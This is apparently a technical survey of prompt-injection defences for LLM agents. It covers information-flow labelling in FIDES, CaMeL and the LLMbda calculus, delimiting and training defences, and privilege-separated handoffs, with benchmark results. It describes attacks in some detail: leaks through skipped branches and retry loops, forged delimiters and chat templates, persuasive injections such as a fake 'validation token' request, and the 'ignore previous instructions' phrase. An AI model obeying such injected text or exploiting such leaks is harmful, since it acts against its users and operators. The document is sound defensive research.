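One email in the context makes every later request untrusted. FIDES avoids this with hidden variables, as in Willison's pattern, but it hides from the model only the values that would make the context's label more restrictive. A policy can then require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow an untrusted variable as its body.

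Some tasks require a decision based on hidden data. One of the paper's examples is a request to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them asks for a meeting:

1. The privileged model, which the paper calls the planner, requests the emails, and the software hides their contents.
2. A quarantined model reads them under constrained decoding and returns a Boolean that indicates whether there is a meeting request.
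3. The planner asks to see the Boolean.
4. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the details into another hidden variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

Under the basic rule, the software would refuse the last step because the planner has seen a value derived from an untrusted email. FIDES therefore adds the data type to the label and ranks types by capacity, with Booleans below enumerations and enumerations below strings. A policy can make an exception for an untrusted Boolean because it gives the attacker at most one bit of influence over the planner. Costa and colleagues consider a Boolean alone unlikely to lead to a prompt injection, which is plausible, but their proof does not cover it. The sender also controls the date, time and guest list in the hidden variable, so a false invitation can go into the calendar unless the policy also requires trusted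 arguments.

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. This property requires a fixed sequence of tool calls to have the same effect on public data from any two starting states that differ only in secret data. The definition ignores how the agent chose the sequence, so an observer may still learn something from the choice. If an agent reads a private letter and then books a hospital visit, the booking reveals part of the letter. They rejected a stronger property, noninterference, as too restrictive for their system because it would in effect forbid any call that might write public data after a call that might read secrets.

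### Two leaks in CaMeL

In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program for the user's request before it sees any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks labels, and asks a quarantined model to extract values when necessary. A hostile email can change a value in the program but can't add a tool call. There is no general proof that CaMeL's label tracking is sound, and Garby, Gordon and Sands found two ways for a secret to escape (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026).

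One of them depends on a branch that the program skips. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether an account balance exceeds a threshold. A program that emails the attacker when the balance is high fails, because CaMeL detects that the email depends on a secret. An indirect version uses two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, which both start as true:

1. If the balance exceeds the threshold, set *tmp* to false. CaMeL now labels *tmp* secret.
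2. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is true, send the email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 2, so CaMeL never labels *rich* as secret and allows the email. When the balance is low, *rich* becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the attacker learns one bit about the balance. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

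The other leak lies outside the tracked program. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after an error, and the loop doesn't carry labels from one attempt to the next. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most information-flow systems tolerate a single bit of this kind, but here an adaptive program can extract a different bit each time. Twenty attempts would be enough to identify any whole-number balance from 0 to 1,048,575. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the risk, but that provides no formal guarantee. A validator's retry loop has the same weakness if its rules depend on private data and an attacker can observe how often it retries.

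### Noninterference in the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value and conversation with a model has a label. A program can copy a conversation, clear it and discard the copy afterwards, so a developer can build a quarantined model out of ordinary language features. Code that a model writes during the run inherits the label of the conversation that produced it.

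Every program in the language provably satisfies a form of noninterference. If two runs start from the same trusted data, differ only in their untrusted inputs, and always finish, then every trusted part of the result has the same probability distribution in both runs. An attacker could therefore rewrite every email without changing the probability of any trusted result. The same theorem applies with secrets in place of untrusted inputs and public results in place of trusted ones.

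The theorem makes an exception for runs that don't finish, including those that a policy check stops. Let *μ* and *ν* be the distributions of trusted results in the two runs, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the probabilities that each run fails to finish. The statistical distance Δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, then satisfies

Δ(*μ*, *ν*) ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2.

If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the distance is at most 0.03. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They also used Lean to write the interpreter that calls the model, so the theorems describe the software that actually runs.

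Noninterference alone is too strict for the triage assistant. The email determines the category, so the category is untrusted, and the assistant can't use it anywhere that requires trusted data. The language therefore has an instruction, *endorse*, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must reply to an email with its category as the subject line, but the email tool accepts only trusted text. The program endorses the category, and the tool then sends the reply.

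A second theorem states that endorsement can't expose secrets, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses. It doesn't establish that the endorsed value is correct. The developer still has to judge that, but the judgement now appears as an instruction in the program. Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES on this point because, when its policy admits a small value, a reviewer can't tell from the run whether the release was harmless or a leak.

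*Bounded endorsement* restricts the instruction to a fixed list of *n* values, so each use gives the attacker a choice of *n* options, or log₂ *n* bits. For the triage assistant's five categories, that is 2.32 bits. Any value outside the list remains untrusted. The program must endorse a copy of the untrusted value, test the copy, and release it only if it is on the list. Testing the untrusted value before endorsing it achieves nothing, because everything that depends on the test becomes untrusted. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the log₂ *n* limit to future work.

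Another version marks each endorsed value and prevents it from being endorsed again. Without such a restriction, an attacker could use one endorsed value to influence code that endorses others.

### Results on AgentDojo

All three systems have results on AgentDojo, whose simulated environments also include a Slack chat workspace. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks (the attacker's goals) across the four environments. They paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment.

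The attack places instructions in untrusted data and exploits knowledge of the agent's tools. The table gives results with GPT-4o. The basic planner puts every tool result into the model's context. The last four columns show the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
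| Basic | off | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | on | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | on | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped the remaining attacks for both planners. Hidden variables mainly helped FIDES complete more tasks. With the checks on, it completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average across the four environments, and about 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The travel agency was an exception because many of its tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the planner has read untrusted text.

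The zeros depend on what counts as an attack. Costa and colleagues removed some of the successes that AgentDojo reported. In several cases, the policy had blocked the tool call but the benchmark had counted the attempt. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as adding a calendar event with no guests. They also excluded attacks that only change the text shown to the user, such as making the agent recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES doesn't try to stop these, so the attacker can still obtain a valid but harmful output.

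The labels also favour the defence. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This makes a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data has no such list of attacks.

The evaluation left out constrained decoding because the team considered it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, and Garby and colleagues confirm that the rule for releasing small values stayed off. The zeros therefore provide no evidence that releasing an untrusted Boolean is safe. The rule would matter most in tasks where the planner must see data before choosing its next action, which make up 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks.

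Garby and colleagues tested an agent called Randori, written in the LLMbda calculus, on the banking environment only. To avoid CaMeL's problem with retries, Randori first develops its program on mock data, where it can make corrections freely, and then writes a final version for the real account. They also ran CaMeL themselves. The 16 user tasks and 9 attacks gave 144 pairs, and they ran each pair three times.

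| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
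| CaMeL, policy on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

Some CaMeL runs didn't finish, so its attack counts cover only completed runs. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error on utility without an attack are about 19 to 27 percentage points either way. That is too wide to tell whether Randori's utility differs from that of CaMeL with its policy off, but CaMeL's utility drops substantially when the policy is on.

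Most of the protection on this benchmark comes from writing the program before reading untrusted data. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a program for the user's task wouldn't contain. For example, an attacker can't trigger a payment in a program that only summarises recent transactions. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels. Even with its policy off, CaMeL resisted all but 5 of 622 completed attacks, which left little for the policy to prevent.

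Modern models may also resist AgentDojo's attacks without any defence. Kravchenko and colleagues omitted the benchmark from their evaluation because they found that current leading models already had an attack success rate of zero on its standard injections. They tested two FIDES configurations on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. The policies in those configurations lacked rules for several things the scenarios required, such as exact recipients and outside approval. The comparison was meant to support a rival system, but it illustrates a general limit of label tracking, which enforces only the policy that someone has written.

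Endorsement explains part of Randori's utility. Without it, the share of tasks completed with no attack fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. But Randori endorsed account numbers and payment amounts taken from files. Bounded endorsement would have rejected these values because they don't come from a short fixed list. The Randori results, like those for FIDES, therefore don't test whether releasing small values is safe in practice.

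Both successful attacks on Randori used the same pair of tasks. The user asks the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori can't complete the task without endorsing whatever the file contains, so removing endorsement would block the legitimate payment along with the attack. Provenance can't distinguish the genuine file from the replacement because both come from the same place and have the same label. A record of the supplier's account number would expose a request to pay a new account, but detecting an inflated amount for a genuine supplier would also require a record of what the company owes.

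## Experiments on marking off untrusted input

FIDES and CaMeL keep their labels in ordinary software, which can refuse a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. Delimiting instead puts the label in the model's input as extra tokens and relies on the model to act on it. No theorem guarantees that it will, so the case for delimiting rests on experiments.

An attacker can defeat a mark by *forgery* or *persuasion*. In forgery, the attacker causes the model to misidentify where the untrusted text ends, for example by putting a closing mark in the middle of an email so that the rest seems to come from the operator. In persuasion, the attacker leaves the marks alone and gives the model a reason to comply with text that is plainly inside them. The false supplier could forge the end of the email or write that company policy gives overdue invoices a priority of 98. The table lists the main kinds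 of marking, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Marking | What the application does | What forgery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delimiters | Puts the same marks around every email | Knowing the marks |
| Random delimiters | Chooses new marks for every email | Guessing the marks |
| Datamarking | Inserts a symbol between all the words | Text that the symbol doesn't break up |
| Encoding | Rewrites the whole email in a code | Text that reads as a command once encoded |
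| Reserved tokens | Uses tokens that no email can produce, with a model trained on them | A convincing imitation of the tokens |

Persuasion remains possible against all five, because the model has to read the email in order to triage it.

### Fixed delimiters and escaping

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three kinds of marking in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The simplest, delimiting, places a document between two symbols and tells the model never to obey instructions between them. The team generated 1,000 documents, each with a request to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, so a summary that mentioned the request did not count. About 60% of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded without a defence. A warning in the prompt made little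 difference, and adding delimiters cut the rate by about half.

The team still advises against fixed delimiters, since anyone who learns the marks can type them. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried an attack that imitates the prompt's layout, with a fake answer to the operator's task followed by a new instruction under the correct heading. It succeeded 96% of the time on an undefended Llama-7B model and 85% when quotation marks enclosed the data. Repeating the operator's task after the data instead lowered the success rate to 39%.

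Programmers usually deal with forged marks by escaping, which means deleting or altering any closing mark in the data. If the closing mark is END, a filter that runs once turns EENDND into END, so it has to run until nothing changes. This would protect a parser, which recognises only the exact mark, but a language model also responds to approximate ones. On the undefended Llama model, Chen and colleagues altered the genuine headings in nine ways, such as changing the capitals, dropping the colon or adding a typing error. Attacks using the altered versions succeeded between 61% and 92% of the time. No filter can list every string that a model might treat as a boundary, and filtering out marks does not stop a persuasive sentence that contains none.

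### Random delimiters

A new random mark for each email defeats an attacker who has read the prompt template. If the mark has *k* characters from an alphabet of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*^*k*. For five characters from an alphabet of 32, that is 1 in 33,554,432.

An attack can also succeed without the right mark. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, allow for this in a formula. Suppose the application picks one of *n* marks at random, a correct guess always succeeds, and an attack with a wrong guess succeeds with average probability *q*. The attacker's overall chance is

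*P* = 1/*n* + *q*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

When *q* is 5%, *P* is 5.95% with 100 marks and about 5.000003% with 33,554,432 marks. Adding marks makes a correct guess less likely but does not change *q*.

The team searched for marks that would reduce *q*. They tested 100 candidates, kept the 20 best, and had a language model produce variations, which yielded 84 marks with a *q* of at most 10%. Long marks made of plain keyboard characters, with explicit words such as BEGIN, worked best. No emoji mark got below 10%. The attacker guessed wrong in all these cases, so the marks' appearance shouldn't have mattered if they worked as a boundary.

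The team tested the random marks on a summarising agent, using 1,200 attacks of 12 known types. With the marks in place, the attack success rate was 1.83% with GPT-3.5, 1.92% with GPT-4, 4.28% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% with Llama 3.3. These figures probably overstate the defence's effectiveness, because the team had selected the marks using variants of the strongest attacks in the same collection.

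### Marking every word and encoding the text

Datamarking, the second of the Spotlighting methods, replaces every space in the document with a symbol such as ^, and the prompt explains that text marked this way is only data. Forging a closing mark achieves little, since the text after it still has symbols between its words. In tests by Hines and colleagues, datamarking reduced the attack success rate on summaries from about 50% to 3.1% with GPT-3.5 and from 40% to zero with an older model, text-davinci-003. On questions about a document, the rates with datamarking were 8% with GPT-3.5 and 1% with GPT-4. Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5's scores on four standard language benchmarks.

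An attacker can avoid the symbols by writing a command without spaces. The team therefore suggests inserting a random symbol at random points between tokens.

Encoding goes further and rewrites the whole document, for example in base64, which represents any text as letters, digits and two symbols. ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, is a weaker choice because applying it twice restores the original. An attacker who knows that the application uses ROT13 can write a command in ROT13, and the application's encoding will turn it back into plain English. Anyone can decode base64 too, but it is hard to write an ordinary email whose base64 form reads as a command.

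With GPT-3.5, encoding the untrusted input in base64 reduced the attack success rate to zero on summaries and 1.8% on questions. But GPT-3.5 was bad at decoding base64, and its performance on ordinary tasks fell sharply. A model that can't decode an email can't follow the commands in it either, so failed decoding may explain some of the reduction in successful attacks. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks, so encoding did not make it less useful for them, but it could also read the attacker's commands.

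It is not certain why marking throughout the text works. Hines and colleagues suggest that it makes the source of the text more obvious to the model, but acknowledge that they lack a clear explanation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a different mechanism for a version in which the application inserted a control token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Tests showed that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, so the model was less likely to interpret them as commands. The protection would probably be weaker in some languages. If this explanation is right, an attacker could succeed by finding wording that the model still interprets as a command after it is broken up, without disguising where the text came from.

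### Reserved tokens and training

Hines and colleagues compare prompts to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as voices. Callers who reproduced the tones made free long-distance calls until phone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Language models have no such channel, but developers can approximate one with reserved tokens and training.

StruQ uses ordinary software to put the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens. The software filters the data repeatedly until no text that would produce those tokens is left. The developers then train the model on a set of examples, half of which are unchanged. Most of the others have an extra instruction in the data, sometimes after a fake answer. The training target is always the answer to the genuine instruction.

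Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on 208 tasks, mostly with an injection that asked for the word "Hacked". The success rate of the forged headings on Llama-7B fell from 96% to zero, and the near misses succeeded at most 1% of the time. Utility hardly changed. In these tests, filtering and training together largely stopped forged headings from working.

Persuasive injections were harder to stop. In one automated attack, a second language model wrote an injection for each task and revised it over about 100 attempts. The defence cut this attack's success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral-7B. Many of the injections were tailored to the operator's request. For example, when the task was to give directions to Hollywood, the attacker asked the model to print the target word to signal arrival. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search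 for an effective string of characters, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace part of this weakness to the training objective. Let *x* be an input that contains an injection, *y*₊ the answer to the operator's instruction, and *y*₋ the answer to the attacker's. StruQ minimises −log *π*(*y*₊ | *x*), where *π* is the model's probability for a reply, which makes the right answer more likely. But a model can produce so many different replies that raising the probability of one may hardly lower the probability of another. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers and minimises

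−log σ( *β* [ log *π*(*y*₊ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*₊ | *x*) − log *π*(*y*₋ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*₋ | *x*) ] ),

where *π*₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the right answer to the attacker's more strongly than it did before.

The table gives the success rate of the strongest of three optimised attacks, including GCG.

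| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

In a separate measurement on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the attacker's answer was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign. Both correspond to very small probabilities, but they are averages over the inputs the team tested, and a different injection can raise the probability. In contrast, a grammar's mask sets the probability of a forbidden token to zero for every input.

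Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, later applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and ran AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded, but utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had partly taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, because its training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data. In an agent's first step, the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model returned nothing.

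Meta-SecAlign instead places about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, and uses the original model's own answers as training targets. With these changes, the 70B model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, up from 59.8% for the undefended model, and the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The team can't fully explain the gain in completed tasks, and other models showed no such gain. GCG attacks still succeeded 47.1% of the time on a test of general instructions, compared with 98.1% for the undefended model.

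### Adaptive attacks on the same defences

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including Spotlighting, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. For Spotlighting and Meta-SecAlign, they used a search in which a language model proposes changes to the injected text and software scores each version against the defended system. Each round builds on the best versions from the previous one. For StruQ, they used reinforcement learning, which also updates the attacking model after each round.

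| Defence | Fixed attacks | GCG, in the developers' tests | Attack by Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | no result | above 95% |
| StruQ | 0% to 1% (Llama-7B) | 58% (Llama-7B) | succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 47.1% | 96% |

Some of the columns use different tasks, but the direction of change is the same in every row. Human attackers were also effective, producing 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting in a public contest with more than 500 participants. The version tested used delimiter tokens, so these results don't show how well encoding would resist attacks.

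The successful injections needed little forgery. One that beat StruQ was written as a system prompt and stated that the software processing the answer expected a "validation token", which was the attacker's word, in the first line. The text contained no reserved token for a filter to remove. A related defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. An injection used against it described the attacker's actions as a credential check that had to come before the user's task. Repeating the request didn't help, because the injection didn't contradict it. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompt-based defences and those that worked without them.

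The attackers in the study had large amounts of computing power and feedback on each attempt, so the 95% rate is not a forecast for ordinary hostile email. The study tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A careless sender with a copied payload may well fail against Spotlighting. The adaptive figures are the relevant ones for a company that wants to know its exposure to an attacker who can practise against a copy of its assistant.

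### Forged chat templates

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured what an attacker gains by imitating a chat model's role markers. They formatted malicious text in tool results with these markers, so that it seemed to come from the operator or the user. A longer version added an invented conversation in which the user and the assistant had already agreed to the attacker's request.

Across six models with published templates, plain injections succeeded on average in 5.18% of AgentDojo cases and 15.13% of InjecAgent cases. The forged layout raised these averages to 32.05% and 45.90%, and the invented conversation raised the InjecAgent average to 52.33%. GLM-4.5 resisted every plain injection on InjecAgent but followed 57.3% of the forged ones. For Grok-2, whose template separates roles only lightly, the success rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. This pattern suggests that training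 models to rely on role markers also makes them more susceptible to good imitations of those markers.

Chang and colleagues also wrapped injections in one model's template and sent them to another model. The attack succeeded more often when the two templates were more similar, and it worked on closed models whose templates are secret. Another model's template generally doesn't contain the target's reserved tokens, so these attacks must have worked largely because the template resembled the target's. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues include fake delimiters among their attacks on Meta-SecAlign, although they assume that a well-written library keeps data in its assigned role.

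### Results on commercial models

The Meta-SecAlign team also tested commercial models, which developers train to give tool results less authority. The team placed each injection in the output of a dummy tool. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a benchmark that places an extra instruction in the data of a simple text task, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. The same training can therefore appear nearly perfect or rather weak, depending on the task.

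In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used PIMiner, an attacker that adapts to its target. It keeps a library of strategies that worked against other models, selects a few that suit the task, and revises the injection over about ten attempts. The table shows how often it succeeded within that limit on AgentDojo and on IPIArena, a benchmark that also covers coding and computer use.

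| Model | AgentDojo, 30 cases | IPIArena, 21 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 42.9% |

The samples are small. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo, 12 successes in 30 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 58%. All three models date from 2025 and have successors, so the percentages don't describe the newest systems. But they do show that near-zero rates on AgentDojo's standard attacks, such as GPT-5's 0.2%, can't be used to predict how a closely related model will fare against an attacker who adapts.

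Adaptive attacks are also coming to need fewer queries and less access to the target model. GCG needs about 256,000 queries per case and access to the model's internals. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning typically need tens of thousands of queries. PIMiner has to build its library first, but can then attack an unfamiliar model with about ten queries per case and no access to the model's internals.

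### How much a rate of zero is worth

A fixed test measures the average success rate of a list of old payloads, but an attacker needs only one payload to work and can keep changing it until it does. The list is also a poor sample of future attacks. Researchers published its entries because they worked on earlier models, and developers may since have trained models on them or adjusted prompts to block them. Many entries share recognisable features, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, which a new attack can leave out.

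Most of the hand-written attacks on StruQ's Llama model failed in all 208 test cases. If those cases were independent draws from one population of attacks, the true success rate in that population would be below about 1.4%, with 95% confidence. GCG attacks come from a different population and succeeded 58% of the time on the same model and tasks. Testing 20,000 more cases with the hand-written attacks would therefore narrow the estimate only for attacks of that kind.

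These experiments measure how much marking untrusted text changes the model's tendency to obey it, for the attacks tested. The reduction can be worthwhile, especially since delimiting takes little effort and datamarking didn't measurably harm performance on ordinary tasks. But marking doesn't establish a boundary like the one a parameterised query or a grammar provides. A company that delimits its email should still choose the assistant's output rules and tools on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

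## Experiments on structured summaries and typed handoffs

Willison's design separates a quarantined model from a privileged one. The privileged model can't complete many tasks if it receives no information from an email, so the designer has to decide what the quarantined model may pass to it. Researchers have tested passing prose in JSON fields, strings selected from a tool's result, and bounded numbers and labels.

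### The OpenClaw ablation

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a prose handoff on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. Their attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Of 461,640 submissions, they kept 41,173 that had succeeded in the contest's first phase, then removed duplicates, leaving 22,899 payloads.

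They first ran every payload against a single undefended agent that used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, read the emails itself and could send email. Only 649 payloads succeeded, or 2.83%. These 649 became the pool for an ablation, an experiment that tests the parts of a design separately and together. The full design has two parts:

- *Isolation.* A reader agent reads the emails and has only one tool, which stores a summary. An actor agent can fetch the summary and send email, but it never receives the emails themselves.
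- *JSON formatting.* The summary has fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. A validator searches it for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

The table shows how many of the 649 attacks succeeded against each version.

| User's task and attacker's goal | Attacks | JSON alone | Two agents alone | Both |
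|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 2 emails; send a message | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Summarise 10 emails; send a message | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Answer from retrieved emails; send a message | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Answer from retrieved emails; leak a budget figure | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 (0%) |

JSON formatting alone failed because it applied only to the summary, and the agent that read the email could still call the email tool. The budget attack succeeded most often, in a setting where one agent could both find the figure and send it.

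The format could also carry the injection itself, because the body summary and the action items are free-text fields, and an instruction fits naturally in a list of action items. In the full pipeline, 63.7% of the summaries contained injected content, so the actor often received part of the attacker's message even though it never saw the original email. Cheng and Tsao argue that the content arrived without the persuasive framing that would have made the actor obey. That is plausible, but they didn't test the effect of framing separately from the rest of the design.

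The validator only logged what it found and let every summary through, so it didn't contribute to the zero result. Blocking the flagged summaries would have stopped many of the leaks, but it could also have blocked legitimate summaries that contain an email address. Cheng and Tsao don't report how many legitimate summaries the validator would have flagged, or whether two agents did their ordinary work as well as one.

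### Reruns, luck and untested attacks

The undefended agent scores 100% on the pool because the pool contains only attacks that had just succeeded against it. A model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so some of the 649 attacks probably succeeded by luck and would fail on a second try. Cheng and Tsao don't report rerunning the attacks on the undefended agent. If JSON formatting had no effect, such a rerun would score about 14%, and the sevenfold improvement they attribute to formatting would come entirely from how the attacks were selected.

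*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a strong effect of this kind with a different pair of agents. Eleven of the attacks succeeded, but none succeeded again in five reruns each, or 55 in total. If all eleven had the same chance of success, it was below about 5.3%, with 95% confidence.

The comparison between formatting and isolation is fairer, because both versions faced the same pool on a fresh run. Formatting alone let through 92 attacks and isolation alone let through 2, a difference far too large to be chance. When JSON was added to the two isolated agents, none got through, but chance could explain that improvement. If JSON had no effect and two attacks succeeded across both versions, both would fall in the version without JSON about one time in four. The experiment is therefore good evidence that isolation works against these payloads, but weak evidence that adding JSON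 improves on it.

Cheng and Tsao also restate their results as shares of all 22,899 payloads, which gives 0.40% for formatting and 0.009% for isolation. The ablation didn't include the other 22,250 payloads, which had failed against the single agent, so these figures are correct only if those payloads would also fail against the new designs.

The attacks were not adaptive either, because contestants wrote them for a single assistant that both reads and sends email. Against two agents, an attacker has to make the reader copy an instruction into the summary and then make the actor follow it. Hu and colleagues tested the copying step on their own reading agent, which forwarded the attacker's text every time. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks defeated eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

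The tasks also made the defence easier because the user wanted only summaries and answers. An agent with no email tool would have scored zero as well. A harder test would require the actor to send a message whose recipient or content depends on an email, so the actor could not treat every request to send something as suspicious.

### Handing over only numbers and labels

A stricter design keeps prose out of the handoff. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, a team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, lets the quarantined model return integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans and enumerated values from a list the developer has vetted. The model can combine these types into objects and short lists. Free text can leave the quarantined model only in an opaque variable, as in Willison's pattern. The team enforces the schema with model providers'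 structured-output features.

The team built shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents, each with and without the defence. In all three tasks, the privileged model needs information from untrusted text before it can choose its next action.

*Shopping.* The agent searches a simulated shop for a product that meets the user's requirements, and a hostile customer can hide an injection in a review. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The two scores have 121 possible combinations, or about 6.9 bits per review. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

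The median limits the influence of a single reviewer. If five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8, and replacing one of the 9s with a hostile 0 leaves it at 8. An attacker who writes most of the reviews can still control the median. The team treats only the reviews as untrusted, but the privileged model also reads the rest of the product page, including the description, which the seller may write on a real marketplace.

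*Calendar.* The agent arranges a meeting by exchanging emails with another person, who may try to extract private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined model converts the emails into a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. An opaque variable holds the meeting's description and location. The privileged model compares the times with the calendar, then either books a meeting or proposes new times, which a separate model puts into an email. The test calendars cover seven days from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. in 63 one-hour slots, so each suggested time conveys just under 6 bits.

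When the agent books the meeting, the software copies the attacker's description from the opaque variable into the calendar, which the privileged model is allowed to read. Unless the software keeps the description marked as untrusted, as the labels in FIDES would, the privileged model could read an injection there during the next scheduling request. The team's test arranged one meeting for each pair of people, so it would not have revealed this.

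*Bug fixing.* The agent repairs open-source software from a bug report that anyone could have written. The defended version works in five steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report, explores the code and returns a handoff. This contains one of 52 bug categories, one of three estimates of the scope of the repair, and a list of suspicious regions of code.
2. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". Ordinary software replaces the file number with the file's path, using an index that it built before the run.
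3. A planner agent receives the handoff and a clean copy of the code, and writes three possible repair plans in plain language.
4. A judge model compares the plans. It can read the bug report, but it returns only the number of the best plan.
5. The privileged agent receives the handoff and that plan, and repairs another clean copy.

The judge lets the bug report influence the repair without passing on any of the report's text. The planner does not receive the report, so the attacker can affect the text of the plans only through the handoff. The judge's choice among three plans adds at most 1.6 bits of influence.

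### The cost of removing free text

The table compares the two versions of each agent. The shopping and calendar agents used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Utility, undefended | Utility, typed handoff | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The small gains in shopping and scheduling could easily be due to chance. The shopping test had 500 requests, and the team counted a request as successful if the agent met it fully in at least three of five runs. The defended agent succeeded on 112 requests and the undefended agent on 109. The calendar test had 100 pairs of people, so the gain there was one meeting. In both tasks, the privileged model needed only a few scores or a list of times to do its work.

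In bug fixing, by contrast, the defence reduced the number of successful repairs by about a third, from 123 to 81. The test used 180 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, after the team had removed feature requests and set some reports aside for development. An earlier version of the paper reported a steeper drop with Claude Sonnet 4, from 49.7% to 14.6%.

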